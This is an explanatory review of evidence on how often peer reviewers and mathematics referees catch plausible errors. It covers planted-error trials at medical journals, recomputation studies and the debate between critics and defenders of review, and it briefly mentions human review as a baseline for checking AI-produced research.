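# How well peer review and mathematical refereeing catch plausible errors

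## How expert review works and how its misses are measured

In peer review, independent experts read research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Each reviewer, called a referee in mathematics, writes a report advising the editor, who makes the decision. Readers tend to treat a peer-reviewed paper as checked. How much they should trust it depends on how often reviewers catch plausible errors, which are mistakes that undermine a result but seem sound to a competent expert. Researchers have tested this in experiments since at least the 1990s, and people now also use the findings as a baseline for how well humans would catch errors in work produced by advanced AI.

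### From submission to decision

Editors do much of the sorting before any reviewer sees a manuscript. In *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, Skipper (2021), the editor in chief of *Nature*, describes the journal's process. An in-house editor with research experience reads each submission and rejects it if the evidence looks too weak for the claims. The editor sends the rest to two or three reviewers, or more if the work spans several disciplines, chosen so that together they can judge all of the methods. Several rounds of revision usually follow. The editors then weigh the reports against the authors' replies and make the decision themselves.

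For journals in general, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimate in *A billion-dollar donation* that of every 100 submissions, editors reject 45 without review, reject 25 after review and accept 30. They call these values speculative. If the estimates are roughly right, journals accept slightly more than half of the papers they send to reviewers.

Reviewers usually get the text and figures, perhaps with some appendices, and less often the data and code. Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025), in *From policy to practice*, examined the policies of 275 ecology and evolution journals and found that 22.6% required authors to supply their data for peer review and 20.7% their code. A further 17.1% left it to the reviewer to ask for the data. Even reviewers who have the files may never run them. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, notes that reviewers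 do not normally repeat or reanalyse a study. They judge whether it is plausible, rigorous and coherent from its methods, its argument and its fit with existing knowledge in the field, so a plausible error can survive review.

All estimates of how long a review takes come from reviewers' own reports. Three surveys that Aczel and colleagues collected gave averages of 8.5 and 6 hours and a median of 5 hours, and a survey of Austrian social scientists in *The political economy of academic publishing* gave 7.35 hours. Some reviewers spend far less. In *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2015), 61% of 203 people who had reviewed at least one randomized trial (a study that assigns patients to treatments by chance) said they spent more than two hours on a manuscript. The other 39% did not report spending that long.

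Most reviewing is unpaid, though some medical journals pay statisticians to review and some finance journals pay for quick reports. *Biology Open* pays £220 per manuscript but withholds the money if a good review does not arrive on time, according to Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*. Reviewers are also hard to find. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* (2025) cites an analysis of 19 journals in which more than 113,000 of over 180,000 invitations were not accepted, so the person who reviews a paper may well not be the editor's first choice.

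Journals do not always ask reviewers to look for errors. Chauvin and colleagues gathered the instructions that 171 medical journals give their reviewers, added tasks from the research literature, and reduced the combined list to 36 tasks, one of which was searching the manuscript for errors or inconsistencies. The reviewers in the survey ranked assessing a trial's risk of bias first, meaning flaws in its design or conduct that would tilt the result, but only 5% of editors clearly asked for it. Editors most often asked for a recommendation on whether to publish, which just 21% of reviewers placed in the top third. The 5% excludes vague requests "to evaluate the quality of the study", but a reviewer who receives only a vague request has to work out alone what to check.

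### How a mathematics journal differs

Mathematics editors typically rely on one referee per paper. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) describes a process in which the referee gets a deadline and few other instructions, and authors accept a wait of more than six months as normal. Editors use only one referee because refereeing takes so much work. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers. The interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours per paper, but one called 50 hours "not unusual" and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks.

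Mathematical refereeing also takes longer. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) reports that the time from submission to acceptance at the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society* fell from 321 days in 2023 to 265 in 2025. *Behind the Scenes at Investigative Ophthalmology & Visual Science* reports that this eye-research journal gets its reviews back in about 16 days and reaches a first decision in about 40. The true difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because a first decision comes well before an acceptance.

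The more important difference is that a mathematical referee has nearly all of the proof on the page, whereas a biologist reviewing a colleague's experiment has to trust that the apparatus worked as described. Greiffenhagen's editors compared reading a proof closely to repeating an experiment. But authors rely on results from other papers and leave out steps they regard as routine. A step that the proof does not justify is a gap, even if the theorem is true, and a gap can contain a serious error. Journals want the referee's view on correctness, but the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Journals* places the final responsibility for it on the authors.

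### What counts as a miss

A visible error is one that the reviewer could have found from the material the journal provided, such as a trial report that lists 200 patients enrolled but 212 analysed. It would be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing that a technician had swapped two trays of samples, because nothing in the manuscript would show it. Which errors are visible depends on the journal's policy, since a bug in the analysis code becomes visible once the journal provides the code. In mathematics, almost every error is visible in this sense, even if it is very hard to spot.

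Two measures describe how well reviewers catch errors. The detection rate is the share of known errors that one reviewer reports. The false acceptance rate is the share of fatally flawed papers that reviewers recommend or journals accept. A low detection rate does not prove a high false acceptance rate, though people often treat it as proof.

A reviewer can find most of the errors in a paper and still make the wrong recommendation. Suppose a report of a drug trial contains nine errors, two of them fatal. The doctors knew which treatment the next patient would get, so they could steer healthier patients towards the new drug, and the analysis left out everyone whose condition got worse. The other seven are lesser faults, such as a mislabelled table and an overstated sentence in the abstract. One reviewer reports the two fatal errors, stops reading and correctly recommends rejection. Her detection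 rate is two in nine, or 22%. A second reviewer finds only the seven lesser faults, which gives him a detection rate of 78%, and wrongly recommends publication after corrections. An editor who has both reports knows about all nine errors and can reject the paper despite the second reviewer's recommendation.

Neither the false acceptance rate nor the detection rate separates skill from harshness. A reviewer who rejected every paper would have a false acceptance rate of zero, and one who complained about every line would detect many errors. A study therefore also has to include sound papers and count how often reviewers reject them or report errors in them.

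Agreement between reviewers is much easier to measure than either rate, because it doesn't require a list of true errors. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the ratings of two reviewers of the same manuscript correlated at only 0.34 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This correlation is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors, because two reviewers can agree on a paper after missing the same flaw, or disagree about its importance when neither doubts that it is correct.

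### Four ways to find out what reviewers missed

The most direct method is to plant errors in a manuscript, either a real one or one written for the study, send it to reviewers and compare their reports with the list of errors. Because researchers know how many errors there are, they can calculate a detection rate more cleanly than with any other method. They can also choose errors that are visible in the text. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those that authors make without noticing, and a trial built on one manuscript provides little evidence about others. Reports also show only what reviewers thought worth mentioning, and some reviewers never reply. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, list two trials at the *British Medical Journal* that each used a single fabricated manuscript. Nearly a third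 of the reviewers in one trial and nearly half in the other dropped out before the analysis.

Studying errors discovered after publication avoids the artificiality, because both the errors and the reviewers who passed them are real. When somebody finds a counterexample to a theorem or a hole in a dataset and the journal prints a correction or a retraction, a historian can work out how long the mistake stood. But this method counts only errors that somebody eventually found. A mistake in a paper that few people read can go unnoticed forever, and Greiffenhagen accepts that many mathematical mistakes may never come to light. The method also leaves out the errors that reviewers catch. When a reviewer finds a fatal error and the editor rejects the paper, the report normally stays confidential (*Nature* will not even confirm that it received a submission), so there is no count of catches to compare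 with the misses. This also makes a rising number of retractions hard to interpret. Aczel and colleagues take the rise as a sign that reviewers often fail to catch important errors, but it could equally come from more people looking for them.

Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. It tests whether the claim holds, which is what readers care about most, and a team can choose which papers to repeat without waiting for someone to become suspicious. But it measures reviewers' performance only indirectly. A finding may fail to recur because the original authors made a mistake, because their sample was unlucky, or because the second team worked under different conditions. Only the first is an error, and reviewers may have had no way to see it. A replication can also miss a real effect by chance, and one large enough to detect the effect four times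 in five will still miss it one time in five. A badly argued paper can also replicate if its conclusion happens to be true.

Recomputation needs no new data. The checker tests the reported numbers against each other, or against the original data and code. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Similar arithmetic can check the results of statistical tests, and Aczel and colleagues cite a finding that 18% of those in psychology journals were incorrectly reported. Reviewers could have found any error that can be detected from the paper alone, so these errors are the fairest to count against peer review, though many are trivial and don't change the conclusion. Errors that turn up only when somebody reruns the code are less fair to count, since most reviewers never had the code. Recomputation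 cannot detect a bad design, or invented data whose numbers are consistent.

### The Cochrane review

None of the four methods shows what review adds, because none compares reviewed papers with similar unreviewed ones. Cochrane, which compiles and assesses medical evidence, looked for studies that did. *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies* (2007) searched the literature up to June 2004 and found 28 studies with a proper comparison group. Nine tested whether it helps to hide the names of authors or reviewers, and they showed no clear effect. Two suggested that review makes papers more readable and better reported, though Cochrane thought these results would not generalize far. Only one small study, in a specialist area, had tested whether peer review is valid, and Cochrane found no methodologically convincing study of its core effects.

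Cochrane warned that the absence of evidence that peer review works was not evidence that it fails. Its search also included only studies with a comparison group. This excluded studies that send a flawed manuscript to a group of reviewers and count the errors they miss, however well the researchers ran them.

The missing experiment would randomly assign manuscripts to be reviewed or published without review, and a reliable judge would later establish which of them were wrong. Few editors would agree to the random assignment, and Aczel and colleagues note that it could raise ethical concerns. Judging the papers may be even harder, because it often takes years of use and criticism to settle whether a paper is correct.

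Later searches have found more trials, but not that one. Bruce and colleagues identified 22 randomized trials by June 2015, only seven of them published after 2004. The trials compared one form of review with another, such as review with and without a checklist. Their main scale for the quality of a finished manuscript scored how fully the research was reported and explicitly excluded the quality of the research itself. Boudreau counted 52 experiments in journals, conferences and funding agencies through 2025. He writes that the experimenters could not observe the true quality of the work under review in any of them.

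## Three views of what the record shows

People who have read the same studies disagree about what reviewers achieve. Critics consider review a weak filter because reviewers miss most errors, including serious ones. Defenders reply that reviewers reject bad papers without listing every fault and improve the papers that get through. Others, including some historians and sociologists of science, think this asks too much of a reviewer's report, because researchers find out whether a result is right by using it over the following years.

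### Reviewers as a weak filter

The best-known critic is Richard Smith, who edited the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) from 1991 to 2004, when the journal ran planted-error trials. In *Peer review*, Smith (2006) wrote that whether review works depends on its purpose. He suggested that one editor may select the best papers just as well. His predecessor, Stephen Lock, made his own choices from a series of submissions before sending them all through the usual process, which chose much the same papers. Smith admits that this is weak evidence, since Lock had designed the process and appointed the people who ran it. He also reported that a systematic review had found little evidence that peer review improves papers, and that most of the *BMJ*'s reviewers spotted only about a quarter of the major errors planted. Reviewers rarely catch fraud either, because they trust the authors' account of what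 they did.

Smith also describes an experiment by Peters and Ceci, who took 12 published psychology papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and sent the papers back to the journals that had published them. The journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine, citing poor quality. Peters and Ceci blamed bias against obscure institutions. Whatever the cause, the journals had reached opposite decisions on nearly identical papers, and those decisions can't both have been right. *What is open peer review?* cites studies suggesting that famous journals do no better than others.

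Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* who founded the international congress on peer review, said, "If peer review was a drug it would never be allowed onto the market." On this argument, the people who run peer review should have to show that it does more good than harm, as a drug company must for its product. Smith, in *Roger Bacon on ignorance and peer review*, makes the same caveat as Cochrane about the missing evidence of benefit, but thinks the evidence of harm is much better. He says review is slow and expensive, and he believes it works against original research. He put the cost at the *BMJ* at about £100 for an average submission and nearer £1,000 for one that went all the way through. Editors share some of the blame for the harm to original research. The *BMJ* reports on a study by Siler and colleagues of 757 papers, in which a leading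 medical journal had turned down 14 of the most cited. Editors had rejected 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

A reviewer who finds a fatal error may keep the paper out of only one journal. Smith (2020) recalls in the *Peer Review* book chapter that Lock followed up the studies the *BMJ* had rejected. Most of them appeared in other journals, and most of the authors had ignored the reviewers' suggestions. Rennie complained that there was "no study too fragmented, no hypothesis too trivial" to end up in print. If he is right, a low false acceptance rate at one journal is weak evidence of how many flawed papers reach readers.

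Critics agree less about the remedy. In 2006 Smith still thought that how to improve review mattered more than whether to abolish it. In *Ineffective at any dose?*, a 2015 article for Times Higher Education, he wanted journals to stop reviewing finished studies and let the world decide which ones mattered. Others accept much of the evidence but would keep the reviewers. In *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), the journal's editors acknowledged "scant objective evidence" that reviewers can identify even planted errors. *Rethinking peer review in medicine* (2025) calls the system "noble in intent but deeply flawed" and encourages journals to publish reviews or name the reviewers. In *Keep calm and carry on* (2022), Houghton uses the same evidence to argue against the alarm over "predatory" journals, which take authors' money and check little. He thinks established journals have many of the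 same faults, and that readers should judge each paper for themselves.

The most recent argument for this view comes from Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026). In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they describe setting groups of AI agents to work on theoretical research and getting more results than the two of them could check. They cite the planted-error trials and the failed replications to argue that human review is weaker than people assume. While Smith concluded from such evidence that journals could do without reviewers, Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that anyone judging AI reviewers should compare them with human reviewers as they actually perform. They say they found few comparable measurements for published proofs, so their argument rests mostly on medicine, psychology and economics, even though much of their agents' output is mathematics.

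### Review works where it counts

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, was unknowingly a reviewer in one of the *BMJ* trials. The journal had put eight errors into a short paper and sent it to 300 people, and the median reviewer found two. In a letter replying to Smith's 2015 article, Greenhalgh recalled telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of the flaws and offered to look more closely, but nobody asked her to. She was sure that many reviewers would have done the same, and she accused the *BMJ*'s staff of treating review as a technical job of "spotting errors" rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement.

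Smith's own description of the *BMJ* helps her case. The journal usually sent a paper to a single reviewer and rejected it if that person gave cogent reasons, so a reviewer who reported three fatal flaws would have given it enough reason to reject. A paper that survived went to a weekly editorial meeting and then to a committee of one or two editors, two outsiders (mostly practising doctors) and a statistician, all of whom were supposed to have read every word. A trial that counts the errors reviewers report doesn't measure any of this. The *BMJ* received about 6,000 papers a year, rejected two-thirds without outside review and published about 8%, so it turned down roughly three in four of the papers it sent to reviewers. Nobody knows how many of those rejected papers were wrong.

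Smith replied that Greenhalgh had no evidence about what other reviewers did and that, as far as he could remember, she was mistaken. He added that the *BMJ* had run similar studies more than once and that some of the planted errors were errors of interpretation. Houghton shares Smith's low opinion of peer review but concedes that in a larger *BMJ* trial some reviewers recommended rejection before they had identified every error.

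Other defenders think critics misunderstand what peer review is for. Smith (2010), in *Classical peer review*, listed four objectives: selecting papers, improving them, detecting errors and detecting fraud. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2011), in *In defence of peer review*, answered that reviewers should advise the editor and the author, and that editors who count reviewers' recommendations as votes are neglecting their own job. She had just spent a week struggling with a new analytic method because a reviewer had convinced her she needed it. Other reviewers had saved her from publishing ignorant mistakes.

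Smith replies that other authors can tell equally good stories about bad reviewers. *An overview of the peer review process in biomedical sciences* cites a study in the *Lancet* in which 400 readers, using a blinded rating scale, judged manuscripts significantly better after review and editing. But that result combines the work of reviewers and editors, and readers can find a paper clearer without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Smith himself writes in the book chapter that review is more useful for improving papers than for choosing them.

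Defenders also doubt that readers could manage without reviewers. Lisa Wells, in a letter printed with Greenhalgh's, pointed to arXiv, the website where physicists and mathematicians post papers without peer review. She wrote that it holds both good and bad work, and that only someone who knows the subject can tell them apart. According to *Decisions, decisions*, a 2017 article in the journal *eLife*, authors, reviewers and editors generally agree that scientific papers should be peer reviewed, and Smith belongs to a small minority. Bishop asked whether all those scientists were deluded. Smith has compared their belief in peer review to belief in the Loch Ness monster.

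In mathematics, defenders argue that errors rarely spread. In 1994, on the mailing list of QED, a project to have computers check mathematics, one contributor said he had never met a false theorem that had disastrous results for other theorems that depended on it. He argued that the well-known mistakes were faulty proofs of theorems that turned out to be true, such as the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Another contributor objected that people forget the false proofs of false statements. The algebraic geometer David Mumford (1994) replied in *Re: Errors in Mathematics* that a whole school of geometers had slipped into publishing falsehoods. Even if the first contributor was right, referees may not deserve the credit, because he said that human mathematicians had noticed the faulty proofs, which could mean referees or people who read the proofs years later.

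### The check that comes after publication

Journals did not originally use referees to make sure that papers were correct. *In referees we trust?*, by the historian Melinda Baldwin (2017), traces the practice to 1831, when William Whewell suggested that the Royal Society in London commission and publish reports on the papers it received, to encourage discussion. The Society soon kept the reports private and used them mainly to avoid printing anything embarrassing. Authors remained responsible for what their papers said. Scientists did not expect referees to protect the literature as a whole until around the end of the nineteenth century, and many journals continued without them. In 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from *Physical Review* because the editor had shown it to a referee without his permission. The journal did not officially require refereeing for every paper until the 1960s.

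According to Baldwin, peer review became necessary for scientific respectability during the Cold War, when American scientists had to defend their public funding to Congress. She quotes Michael Eisen, a cofounder of the publisher PLOS, who says the label means that "a few (1–4) people read it over and didn't see any major problems." If editors promise only that, they can keep the promise and still publish a paper with a hidden error.

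The history does not settle what reviewers should do today. Baldwin herself describes how scientists have repeatedly changed the purpose of refereeing to suit their needs, and some editors now want it to keep out bad work. *From novice to expert*, an editorial from 2025, says that in a perfect world peer review would keep papers below a minimum standard of rigour out of the literature. Horrobin (1990) had already argued that quality control is only a means to an end. He wrote that review in biomedical science must ultimately have the same aim as medicine, which requires innovation as well as quality control. By his standard, reviewers who stopped every flawed paper could still fail if they also stopped the best new ideas.

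In *On Peer Review* (2010), on the blog Occam's Typewriter, a scientist defending peer review wrote that good reviewing might ensure that researchers have done a study properly, but that other experimenters have to find out whether the finding is right by repeating it and building on it. *The Multiple Routes to Credibility*, written for political scientists, similarly treats review as one of several practices that make a claim credible, and argues for reforming it rather than abandoning it. Smith also regards publication as a stage of peer review and says that readers demolish many studies that reviewers had passed, but he disagrees that review before publication is worth keeping.

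On this view, a single reviewer's detection rate measures only the first check. A fair figure for how well experts catch errors would count all the errors that reviewers, readers and later researchers found over, say, ten years. That figure should be higher than one reviewer's, though people might rely on a wrong result for years before anyone corrected it.

Later researchers, however, sometimes try to reproduce a result because they want to use it in their own work, rather than to check it. For *Self-correction in science*, the sociologists Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed 60 members of the board of reviewing editors at *Science*. They call this kind of attempt an integrative replication and distinguish it from a diagnostic replication, which tests whether a claim is true. They found that integrative replications often give ambiguous evidence about the original claim. A biologist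 who can't get another laboratory's technique to work may suspect the paper or her own handling of the cells, and she can switch to a different technique without finding out which was at fault.

Several researchers doubt that later checks are reliable. Ioannidis argues in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* that correction does not always happen by default. Von Hippel writes in *When Does Science Self-Correct?* that errors can be very hard to remove from the scientific record. Von Hippel (2022) gives examples of correction working and failing. Citations of an article on "power posing", the claim that an expansive posture changes people's hormones and appetite for risk, fell by 42% after several replications and meta-analyses failed to support it. But when a graduate student found data errors that almost completely invalidated a sociology article, hardly anyone seemed to notice.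 Houghton cites a survey in which 59% of oncologists had noticed errors in cancer publications but only 13% had reported one.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. What does a low detection rate mean? Smith thinks that reviewers fail to see most errors. Greenhalgh thinks that they stop listing them once they have found enough to reject the paper. Much depends on what reviewers who reported few errors told the editor to do.

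2. Can anyone raise it? Smith has written that training, checklists, hiding authors' names and opening up the process make little difference. A commentator quoted by the journalist Jane Feinmann wants compulsory postgraduate training for reviewers, who he thinks "miss a lot".

3. What does a journal certify when it accepts a proof? The referee may have checked every step, or may have checked the main idea and trusted the author with the rest.

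4. Do the errors that survive do any harm? A mistake in a paper that nobody uses costs little. But Houghton reports that the 1998 *Lancet* paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism collected 820 citations after the journal retracted it, compared with 643 before, though some of those citations may have been refutations.

5. Were the findings that later failed visibly flawed? Smith counts failed replications against peer review, which assumes that the errors behind them were visible. People who leave the truth of a finding to later experimenters make no such assumption.

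6. Does any of this apply to work produced by AI? The human record comes from a system in which reviewers take a second look at work that its authors have already checked. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that this first look disappears when agents produce results faster than the people running them can read.

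## How many planted errors reviewers find

Most of the trials that count planted errors come from medical journals. In those that planted serious errors, the average reviewer reported about a quarter to a third of them. In two of the trials, though, more than half of the reviewers recommended rejecting the manuscript. Smith can therefore cite these trials as evidence that reviewers miss serious errors, and Greenhalgh can reply that most reviewers still make the right recommendation.

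### Trials at medical journals

*Multiple Blinded Reviews of the Same Two Manuscripts* (1994), one of the earliest trials, tested whether a manuscript's language affects how reviewers rate it. Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson wrote two manuscripts with flawed methods and sent them to Scandinavian reviewers, 156 of whom replied. Each reviewer read one manuscript in English and the other in a Scandinavian language. Reviewers tended to give the English versions better marks, although the flaws were the same. The main result was a mark for quality, so the trial is better evidence about how reviewers judge flawed work than about how many flaws they find.

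Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious paper containing 10 major and 13 minor errors to all 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which published the results as *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998). The paper reported a drug trial in which intravenous propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. The 203 reviewers who replied missed two thirds of the major errors on average, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. It is much harder to judge a paper correctly after missing that problem than after overlooking a missing detail in the methods.

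*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, reported a trial at the *BMJ*. Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed, put eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. They wanted to know whether reviewers do better if the journal hides the authors' names or asks reviewers to sign their reports. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. Neither change made any difference, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

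Reviewers found two errors on average, but the number varied widely. Christopher Martyn, one of Godlee's coauthors, retold the trial in *Some questions from Socrates*, an imaginary conversation between the philosopher and a journal editor. The editor admits that a few reviewers commented on four or five errors and more managed one or two, while "quite a lot didn't detect any". According to *The Peer Review Process*, a review article, nobody found more than five. Greenhalgh almost certainly took part in this trial. Smith's account in Times Higher Education has 300 reviewers instead of 420, but it gives the same eight errors and the same maximum of five.

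The largest trial also took place at the *BMJ*. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, started from three published papers, each reporting a randomized trial of a way to organize clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and places, and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Of 1,256 reviewers they assessed, 609 agreed to take part. The reviewers got the journal's standard guidance and three weeks to reply, and the second and third papers followed over the next several months. A short training course, which some reviewers received after the first paper, had only a slight effect.

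Two researchers separately counted the major errors identified in each report, without knowing who had written it. Their counts agreed closely (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the result.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found that, before any training, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The averages were 2.71 for the second paper and 3.0 for the third. These are detection rates of 29%, 30% and 33%. The later averages include reviewers who had taken the training. Reviewers without training reported an average of 2.13 major errors in the second paper and 2.71 in the third, so the second paper's errors may have been harder to find.

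Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. Houghton reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, which is large compared with the average of 2.58 major errors reported. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average would have reported four or five major errors, and a reviewer one below would have reported at most one. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* mentions a trial with nine planted errors in which nearly 25% of reviewers found at most one. An editor who relied on one reviewer could therefore get a thorough criticism of the methods or almost none.

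### Good news and famous names

Reviewers also seem to report fewer errors when they like the result. For *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a report on a trial of antibiotics in surgery, both with the same planted errors. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other, but the versions were otherwise almost identical. Two orthopaedic journals, the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, sent them to their reviewers, and 210 replied.

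Reviewers of the positive version reported an average of 0.41 errors, and reviewers of the other version 0.85. They recommended publication for 97% of the positive manuscripts and 80% of the others. They also gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although the two methods sections were identical.

The difference in errors has at least two possible explanations. Reviewers may have read the version that found no difference more suspiciously and noticed more errors, or they may have noticed the same errors in both versions and mentioned them only when they wanted to justify a lukewarm review. A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to find one, which would make some extra scrutiny reasonable but would not explain why reviewers gave identical methods higher marks in the other version. Under either explanation, the same kind of reviewer reported twice as many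 errors in one version as in the other, so researchers can't treat the detection rate as a fixed measure of skill. Readers are also more likely to act on a report that a treatment works, the kind of report in which reviewers named fewer errors.

*Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* later took part in a similar trial, this time on the effect of authors' reputation. Kanu Okike and colleagues wrote a manuscript about communication and safety during surgery and put five errors into it. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) describes the errors as "subtle", and The Scientist's *Study* adds that some were numerical. Of the 119 reviewers, 62 saw the names of the supposed authors, two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and 57 saw no names. Reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance 87% of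 the time, compared with 68% for those who didn't, but the two groups found about the same number of errors.

Godlee's reviewers reacted to hidden names in the opposite way. Those who did not know who had written the paper were less likely to recommend rejection, with about half the odds of the other reviewers, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.3 to 1.0) only just excludes no effect. Perhaps reviewers were more impressed by the names of two past presidents than by those on the *BMJ* paper. In both trials the names seem to have affected the recommendation without changing how many errors reviewers reported.

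### Readers who knew there was something to find

Reviewers usually don't know whether a manuscript contains serious errors. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues explicitly asked 260 people to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published article. A discrepancy was a pair of statements that could not both be true. Nobody had planted these errors. The article reported a study of stem cells for heart failure and had passed peer review, later criticism and a second statistical review.

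Arithmetic alone was enough to find many of the discrepancies. The control group had 200 patients, so every percentage of the group should have been a multiple of 0.5%, yet one was 18.1%. The group's oxygen uptake went from 1,546 millilitres a minute to 1,539, a fall of 7, but the table gave the fall as 29.3. The patients recorded as attending a check-up apparently included some who had already died or dropped out of the study.

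The researchers knew of 37 discrepancies beforehand, and the participants found two more. With 260 readers and 39 discrepancies, there were 10,140 possible detections. Readers made 474 of them and missed the other 95.3%. Most readers (62%) found no discrepancies, although one found 26. The most commonly noticed discrepancy was a difference between the two groups' heart function at the start of the study, which 82% of readers missed. Nobody worked out that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

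The scoring was generous. Readers who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in the table. The researchers also dropped a group of statistical errors from the count after their own paper's reviewers objected that it was unfair to expect readers to report them.

The 4.7% detection rate is a poor estimate for journal reviewers. Half of the participants were medical students, only 37% had published anything, and the median time spent on the article was 20 minutes. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables, and many had been thinking about the conclusions instead. Among participants who had published research and spent at least the median time, the detection rate was higher but still only 11.5%. Cole and colleagues had also criticized the article before and chose it because it had so many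 discrepancies, which made it unusually easy to find at least one.

Many journal reviewers might do no better with the tables, because a reviewer weighing the whole argument may never recalculate a percentage. Cole and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers rarely noticed problems in tables and figures. They also point out that editors hope readers will check for discrepancies, while readers assume the editors already have.

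The table below lists the results. The detection rates are not strictly comparable, because some researchers planted major errors and others minor ones.

| Study | People who replied | Errors in the manuscript | Average found | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nylenna and colleagues, 1994 | 156 Scandinavian reviewers | Flawed methods in two manuscripts | Measured by marks for quality | English versions tended to get better marks |
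| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 emergency medicine reviewers | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors | 59% advised rejection |
| Godlee, 1998 | 221 *BMJ* reviewers | 8 | 2 (25%) | Rejection less likely when names were hidden |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 *BMJ* reviewers for each paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58 major (29%) | 58% to 70% advised rejection |
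| Second paper | As above | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.71 major (30%) | 76% of untrained reviewers advised rejection |
| Third paper | As above | 9 major, 5 minor | 3.0 major (33%) | 74% of untrained reviewers advised rejection |
| Emerson and colleagues, 2010 | 210 orthopaedic reviewers | The same errors in two versions | 0.41 if the result was positive, 0.85 if not | 97% and 80% advised publication |
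| Cole and colleagues, 2015 | 260 readers, half of them students | 39, none of them planted | 1.8 (4.7%) | Readers gave no recommendation |
| Okike and colleagues, 2016 | 119 orthopaedic reviewers | 5 | About the same with and without names | 87% advised acceptance with famous names, 68% without |

### Which errors reviewers find

In all three papers that Schroter and colleagues used, reviewers found biased randomization more often than any other error. Reviewers of clinical trials learn early to check whether doctors could influence who got which treatment, and they can usually tell from a single paragraph in the methods section.

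Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the first paper reported its biased randomization, compared with less than 40% of the others. About two thirds recommended rejection, so roughly half of all reviewers reported the error. It was the easiest of the nine major errors to find, and it could have invalidated the whole trial.

Reviewers often missed errors about the context of a study, such as a poor reason for doing it, and Schroter and colleagues warn editors about these in particular. To find such an error, a reviewer has to know other research and be willing to ask whether the authors have described it fairly, because checking the methods section line by line won't reveal it.

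In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur assessed real reports by 45 reviewers on 12 published articles. He judged the reviewers effective at finding errors in the study itself, but weaker at finding errors in the underlying beliefs that led researchers to expect a particular result. His favourable verdict on the first kind conflicts with the trials that used planted errors, but it is weaker evidence because nobody had a complete list of the errors in the 12 articles, so he could not calculate a detection rate. His sample also excluded manuscripts that the *BMJ* had rejected on reviewers' advice.

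Reviewers therefore do best at finding familiar types of error where they expect them. They do worse when they have to compare numbers in different tables, or check a conclusion against results several pages earlier. Several of the planted errors were also crude, and Schroter and colleagues describe their three papers as straightforward accounts of trials. Reviewers who report a third of such errors would probably report a smaller share of plausible ones.

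### Whether reviewers stop once they have enough

Greenhalgh attributes the low counts to reviewers stopping early. In her letter to Times Higher Education, she described firing off "a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" before returning to one's day job. She suspected that the researchers had ignored covering letters like hers. Schroter and colleagues also accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough to condemn a paper.

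If the counts were low mainly because reviewers stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper, those who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors than the rest. Reviewers who ask for revisions have to list everything that needs fixing, since any error they leave out may end up in print.

In a trial at the *BMJ*, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. Baxt and colleagues found the same pattern. The 117 reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, the 67 who wanted a revision identified 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper identified 17%.

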